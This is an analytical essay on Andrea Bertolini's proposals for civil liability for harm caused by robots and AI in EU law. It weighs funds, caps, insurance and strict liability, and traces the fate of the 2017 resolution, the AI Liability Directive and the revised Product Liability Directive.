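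An expert group advising the European Commission rejected electronic personhood in 2019 because existing people and companies could bear the liability. It also warned that an electronic person would limit what victims could recover. Bertolini replied that ordinary companies limit liability too, and that courts can act against owners who abuse this protection. The law could require an electronic person to hold insurance or post a bond equal to the highest reasonable estimate of its liability. He answered the suggestion that contributors could form an ordinary company by saying that they might not want to. A chip maker, for instance, may prefer not to share a software developer's liabilities, but the law could require it to.

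These replies show that electronic personhood could work. But setting the bond requires an estimate of the likely harm, which insurers lack. Electronic personhood therefore gives the victim a party to sue but doesn't make the risk easier to price.

### Less care, uncertain levies and incomplete compensation

Insurance can weaken a producer's reasons to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The earlier precaution costs €60 and prevents €80 of expected harm, but a fully insured producer that pays the same premium either way gains nothing from it. An insurer can make the producer pay the first part of each claim, but if the producer pays the first €2,000 of an €8,000 loss, the precaution saves it only €20, so it will still not spend €60. Lowering the premium by €80 for producers that take the precaution would work only if the insurer knows how much harm the precaution prevents.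 The usual remedies for moral hazard therefore need data as well.

A fund financed by a flat levy also weakens producers' incentive to make their products safe. Bertolini acknowledges this and would rely on safety standards, administrative penalties and criminal law to keep producers careful. How well this works depends on the quality of the standards. In his Robohub article, he complained that the European rules on medical devices covered everything from surgical gloves to exoskeletons. Under his prosthesis proposal, producers would have to meet much more specific standards before they gained protection from lawsuits. If a government adopted the fund before the standards, it would remove one incentive for safety before the replacement was ready.

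A fund also has to set its levy without good data. In the first invented example of a new robot, the expected loss was between €0.20 and €2,000 per machine per year, and a fund would have to choose from the same range. But a fund can recover from setting its price too low more easily than an insurer can. An insurer that charges too little loses its own money, and if it later raises its price to make up the loss, customers can move to a cheaper rival. A fund with a compulsory levy can start at €20, pay the early claims with public money and raise the levy afterwards, though future users or taxpayers pay for its mistakes. It should also publish its claims data so that private insurers can eventually set premiums and take over.

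An insurer can sell cover at a guessed price, as DustCart's did, so the sale of policies alone does not show that this stage has arrived. Premiums that differ between safer and more dangerous models because of their recorded accidents would be a better sign.

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI systems that advise clinicians are difficult to fit into a fault-based compensation system, which is another reason to compensate medical errors without proof of fault. Their argument supports Bertolini's doubts about asking victims to prove who made a mistake. It does not show that a fund is better than insurance, since a strictly liable hospital can also compensate patients without proof of fault and insure itself.

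The hardest objection to answer is that caps leave victims short. The 2014 paper accepted that a low cap undercompensates victims and that no-fault plans normally pay less than a court would, but victims are paid faster and with more certainty. Whether they are better off depends on the size of their loss. Under a €200,000 cap, someone with an €8,000 loss, too small to be worth suing over, can recover all of it. Someone with a €1 million loss would receive €200,000, whereas a lawsuit with an even chance of success would yield an expected €400,000 after €100,000 in legal costs.

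A capped fund therefore helps most with the small claims that Bertolini says product liability neglects, and can harm seriously injured people, for whom suing already made sense. Letting them sue for the remainder would protect them but bring back the unpredictable liability that the cap was meant to remove. A government could instead set a low cap on what the producer contributes and a higher one on what the victim receives, and cover the difference with public money. This would fit Bertolini's proposal to subsidise prostheses better than a single low cap would, because the public would help pay for a technology it wants.

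## From his advice to EU law: what was taken up and what was not

Normally only the European Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament can ask for one, then amend and vote on the Commission's proposal. Most of Bertolini's advice went to Parliament, so even a resolution in line with his advice did not change the law by itself.

### The 2014 paper and the 2017 resolution

Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs commissioned Bertolini and Palmerini's paper, which is in the collection by Heusel and colleagues, for a workshop on 24 September 2014. Besides making proposals for cars, prostheses and care robots, they argued for acting early. They also warned that if European rules were too strict, companies elsewhere would build the robots, and Europeans would buy machines whose design Europe could no longer influence. They wanted narrow, frequently updated technical standards to keep products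 safe, and liability rules to handle compensation.

On 16 February 2017 Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. It asked the Commission to assess whether strict liability or a "risk management approach" should apply (paragraph 53). The second approach focuses on the person able to minimise risks and deal with their effects, whether or not that person was negligent (paragraph 55). Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars (paragraph 57), and a fund for damage that no policy covers (paragraph 58). The options it listed for the Commission to study included compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and, in the long run, electronic personhood (paragraph 59).

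This is close to Bertolini's list, and the committee behind the resolution had commissioned his paper, so the paper plausibly influenced the resolution. The similar wording does not prove it, because economists who study law had argued for decades that liability should fall on whoever can avoid accidents at the lowest cost.

Bertolini welcomed the resolution in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (April 2017). He cited paragraphs 53 and 55 in support of replacing fault with a risk management approach "based on absolute liability rules". Paragraph 53, however, presents strict liability and risk management as alternatives, while Bertolini combines them. He also cited paragraphs 57 to 59, which better support his view that the choice between insurance, funds and exemptions depends on the class of robot, its market and whether insurers can cover the risk.

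He did not discuss paragraph 56, which fits his approach worst. It would make liability proportional to the instructions a party gave the robot and to the robot's autonomy, so the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility. A court would have to find out who taught the robot what, an inquiry that the single entry point is meant to spare victims. The rule could work only at the recourse stage, between businesses.

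### The Commission's expert group

The Commission responded by appointing two groups of experts, one of which reported on new technologies in 2019. That group recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that can seriously harm the public. If there are two operators, such as a company that runs delivery robots and another that keeps updating their software, the group said the one with more control over the risk should be liable. This is closer to Bertolini's rule than anything in the 2017 resolution, but again the record contains no evidence of his influence beyond the similarity.

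Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo criticised the report in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2021. They objected that it did not define "emerging digital technologies", which left companies unsure whether its rules covered their products. They also rejected its division of technologies into high and low risk. Bertolini had already argued that nobody can sort new devices this way without accident data.

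Their remaining objection was to the report's reliance on rules of evidence, such as a presumption against a company that fails to record what its system did. Such rules improve a victim's chances in court but do not pay for her lawyers. Take the earlier example of an €8,000 loss and €6,000 in costs. If a presumption raises her chance of winning from 50% to 80%, her expected result is:

*0.8 × €8,000 − €6,000 = €400*

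If triggering the presumption costs another €1,000 in legal work, she is back to an expected loss. This objection applies better to the Commission's subsequent 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), than to the experts' report. The experts had proposed rules of evidence alongside strict liability for operators, but the Commission kept only the rules of evidence.

### The 2020 study and Parliament's draft regulation

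On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted a draft regulation on liability for AI and asked the Commission to propose it as law. Axel Voss, the German member who led on the file, had presented his own draft in April. Bertolini delivered his study to the committee handling the file in July, so it could have affected only the later amendments.

The two texts share the idea that liability should follow control and benefit, but they differ on most of what was distinctive in Bertolini's advice:

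| | Bertolini, July 2020 | Parliament, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | Usually one party, chosen for each class of technology | All operators of the system, jointly |
| Scope | One class at a time | All AI, with strict liability for a list of high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest |
| Duty to insure | Where insurers can assess the risk | Every operator of a high-risk system |
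| Caps | Proportionate to the risks of each class | €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property or economic loss |
| Funds | A possible answer where insurance fails | No publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance |

The €2 million cap covered everyone injured in the same incident. If a driverless bus injured 30 passengers, they would receive about €67,000 each on average, however bad their injuries. In a study for Parliament published in 2025, Bertolini called the figure excessive for a smart-home device and inadequate for a driverless car accident involving several people.

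Parliament's position on funds mattered more. It accepted that member states might set up temporary funds in exceptional cases, but it did not want EU public money to fill gaps in insurance. An operator that no insurer was willing to cover would still have had to buy insurance. Bertolini thought compulsory insurance would amount to a ban in that situation.

His main complaint about the draft was joint liability. He explains it with a standard law textbook example in which two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a third hunter. Both did the same dangerous thing, so it seems fair to make both pay when nobody can tell whose bullet it was. With AI, he writes, it is as if nobody knew whether the victim had been shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch. A firm that maintained a robotic arm properly has no liability to share if the wearer steered it badly. The victim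 would have to sue every operator to be sure of reaching the right one.

This depends on how one reads the draft. Its main rule would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for any harm the system caused, and a court could have applied it without asking which operator's part of the risk had led to the accident. Bertolini thinks this reading conflicts with the text. He adds that it would lead every operator to insure against all the harm from the same accident. The second objection is stronger because it holds even if he is wrong about the text.

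In 2025 he described the draft as the only legislative text so far to take into account the experts' recommendations, including those in his own study. That is fair for strict liability but too generous for the single payer and the class-by-class method, which the draft left out.

### Why he finds the revised Product Liability Directive inadequate

The Commission did not propose Parliament's draft. In 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which gives companies safety duties before and after they sell an AI system. In 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) and a revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD). Parliament and the member states adopted the revised PLD in October 2024.

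Bertolini assessed both in his second study of AI liability for the Committee on Legal Affairs, published on 24 July 2025 with the same main title as the first. He calls the change of direction a "great reversal". In 2017 EU institutions planned binding rules on liability and voluntary principles for almost everything else. By 2025 they had binding rules on safety and no liability law written for AI.

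His case against the revised PLD begins with how rarely people used the old one. A study for the Commission counted 798 court cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, about two per country per year. Claimants won no more than 60% of them, and courts decided 20% under other laws. The count leaves out settlements, so it understates how often victims were paid, but it fits his view that most people with small losses never sue.

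The revised directive covers software, which the old one did not mention. Bertolini argues that it keeps the features that made the old one ineffective:

- A producer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.
- The owner still cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself. In 2016 Italy's highest court considered a camper van worth over €70,000 that had caught fire, and would allow a claim only for the belongings inside. The owner of an automated car that drives into a guard rail would have the same problem.
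- A defect still means a lack of safety. If a scanner short-circuits and burns a patient, it is defective. If diagnostic software misses a tumour, Bertolini says, it has performed badly, which is a different thing.
- The directive covers products, while many companies will use AI to provide services.

Bertolini's point about performance is weaker than he suggests. In a 2015 case that he cites for another purpose, the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a batch with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective. A pacemaker that stops working is unsafe because it performs badly, and a court could say the same of software that misses tumours. Bertolini accepts that courts might stretch the definition in this way, but objects that the outcome would depend on the judge.

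He makes a similar objection to the new rules of evidence. A victim can ask the court to order the producer to disclose information, but she must first show that her claim is plausible, and the producer can then give her more documents than she can work through. A judge may also presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, if the complexity of the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Depending on how readily judges apply this presumption, it could amount to something close to absolute liability or be of no use to victims. Bertolini would not mind absolute liability if the law imposed it openly, because producers could then plan for it. Under the revised directive they cannot tell in advance how strict their liability will be, which is one of the obstacles to insurance that he described in 2016.

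The reform did help small claims in one way he does not mention, by dropping the old directive's exclusion of property damage below €500. But someone with a €400 loss would still need a very cheap way to prove it.

### Why he finds the AILD worse

The AILD would have left each country's fault-based liability in place and made fault easier to prove. Its central rule let a court presume that the defendant's fault had influenced what the AI system did. To use it, the victim had to show three things:

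1. The defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm.
2. It was reasonably likely that this had influenced the system.
3. The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

Bertolini tests this on a partly automated car that leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. The steering may have failed, or the driver may have switched the automation off or ignored a warning to take over. The parked vehicle's owner has to show that the AI system caused the damage, which first requires ruling out the driver as the cause, the hardest part of the case. Bertolini therefore thinks the presumption helps only victims who have already proved most of their case. A court could avoid this by treating the whole car as the AI system, but that would bring the rule close to strict liability without openly acknowledging it.

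He also thought the AILD would fit badly with national law. Courts usually judge a doctor's fault by what that doctor should have known and done. For high-risk systems, the AILD defined fault as breaching specific duties, such as the duty to follow the instructions for use. A doctor who followed the software's instructions but ignored obvious symptoms might be at fault under national law but not under the AILD. Two doctors who made the same mistake could face different tests because only one had used AI.

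The Commission considered strict liability for some AI uses, possibly with compulsory insurance, but postponed the question to a review five years after the directive took effect. This was the clearest case of the EU considering Bertolini's main proposal and choosing something else.

### Four options, and the one he prefers

By July 2025 the Commission was planning to withdraw the AILD. Bertolini set out four options for Parliament, which he ranked as follows, from best to worst:

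- **Option 4:** turn the AILD into a strict liability law for high-risk AI systems, ideally as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.
- **Option 3:** turn it into a fault-based law for the same systems, under which the defendant must prove that it met specific duties, such as monitoring the system and installing updates.
- **Option 1:** withdraw it and leave the matter to the revised PLD and national law.
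- **Option 2:** adopt it unchanged.

He rejects the last two because each country would develop its own rules. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. He ranks adoption last because a weak EU law would also block a better one. The PLD gives some support to this political prediction, since the EU took almost 40 years to replace it.

Bertolini calls the experts' agreement on strict liability "absolute", but in his own table of six expert reports, four favour it, including his, and two do not address the question. He also repeats his claim that liability does little for safety, and misreports the evidence. He writes that the number of small-aircraft accidents was unchanged 20 years after Congress limited manufacturers' liability, but Helland and Tabarrok, whom he cites, found that accidents became less likely.

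Under Bertolini's preferred law, the victim would claim against a single operator, the business that controls the system and benefits from it. He describes the operator as the last party in contact with the victim that used the system to provide a product or service. The operator could escape liability only for an event outside anyone's control, and perhaps when the victim had been totally reckless. After paying the victim, it could try to recover the money from others responsible. A company that had paid many customers for the same fault could combine those losses into one claim against the manufacturer, a claim no single customer could afford to bring.

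He then offers an alternative that fits the AI Act better. Liability would fall on both the "provider", which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally. He prefers this to naming only one of them. He sees little risk of confusion, because simple facts would show which of the two the victim had dealt with. But he also says joint liability could give victims extra protection, which would bring back the duplicate insurance he criticised in Parliament's draft.

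The alternative is also hard to reconcile with his 2020 advice to shield doctors from liability for diagnostic software. In 2025 he classes a doctor in private practice who uses such software as a deployer. If deployers are strictly liable, the doctor would be the first to pay compensation for the software's mistakes.

Bertolini's ideal framework sets no cap on damages and leaves insurance to the market. He argues that a company that knows it will have to pay can estimate its exposure and buy cover. The framework makes clear who is liable, but accident data would still be missing. For a new device with few users, unlimited strict liability could have the technology-chilling effect he warned about in earlier work. In those cases, the funds and caps he proposed earlier would still be needed.

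### Has he changed his mind about risk categories?

In 2020 Bertolini rejected dividing AI into high and low risk. In 2025 he recommended a liability law for high-risk systems only, though he still calls class-by-class regulation the better method. He accepts the AI Act's high-risk category because the Act is now law, and a liability law that divided AI differently would be hard to apply alongside it.

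The Act's high-risk systems differ widely, and Bertolini notes that it contains no method for calculating their effects on people. He does not claim that the high-risk category measures danger. Two similar industrial robots can be classified differently, one as high-risk and the other not. He finds this tolerable for safety rules but more troubling for liability, because the victim of one robot would have a much stronger claim than the victim of the other.

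He therefore sets two conditions. The first is an official procedure to certify whether a system is high-risk. Under the Act, some providers can declare that their own system is not high-risk, and a court might disagree years later, after an accident. *The Brussels Sphinx's Riddle* (Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025) is entirely about what the category means, which suggests how much room for dispute it leaves. The second condition is that the law should not create a separate liability rule for all other AI. The Act defines AI so broadly that such a rule could cover a smart toothbrush and might in time displace much of national liability law.

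With this concession, lawmakers would need to pass one law rather than a dozen, which is easier and answers the objection that his method would take too long. But the concession also gives up much of what the method was meant to achieve. The Act's list includes both software that screens job applicants and safety components in machines. One liability rule cannot make the right party pay in both cases, and no insurer would price them together.

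### Where EU law stands in December 2026

The Commission had announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the AILD because it saw no prospect of agreement. Voss wanted to keep working on the proposal, but Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary that May. The Commission later withdrew it, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* notes. The EU ended up with Option 1, Bertolini's third choice of four.

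The revised PLD is therefore the main EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Mondaq's *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date. If an automated car sold in November 2026 crashes in 2030, the victim's claim against its producer will still fall under the 1985 rules.
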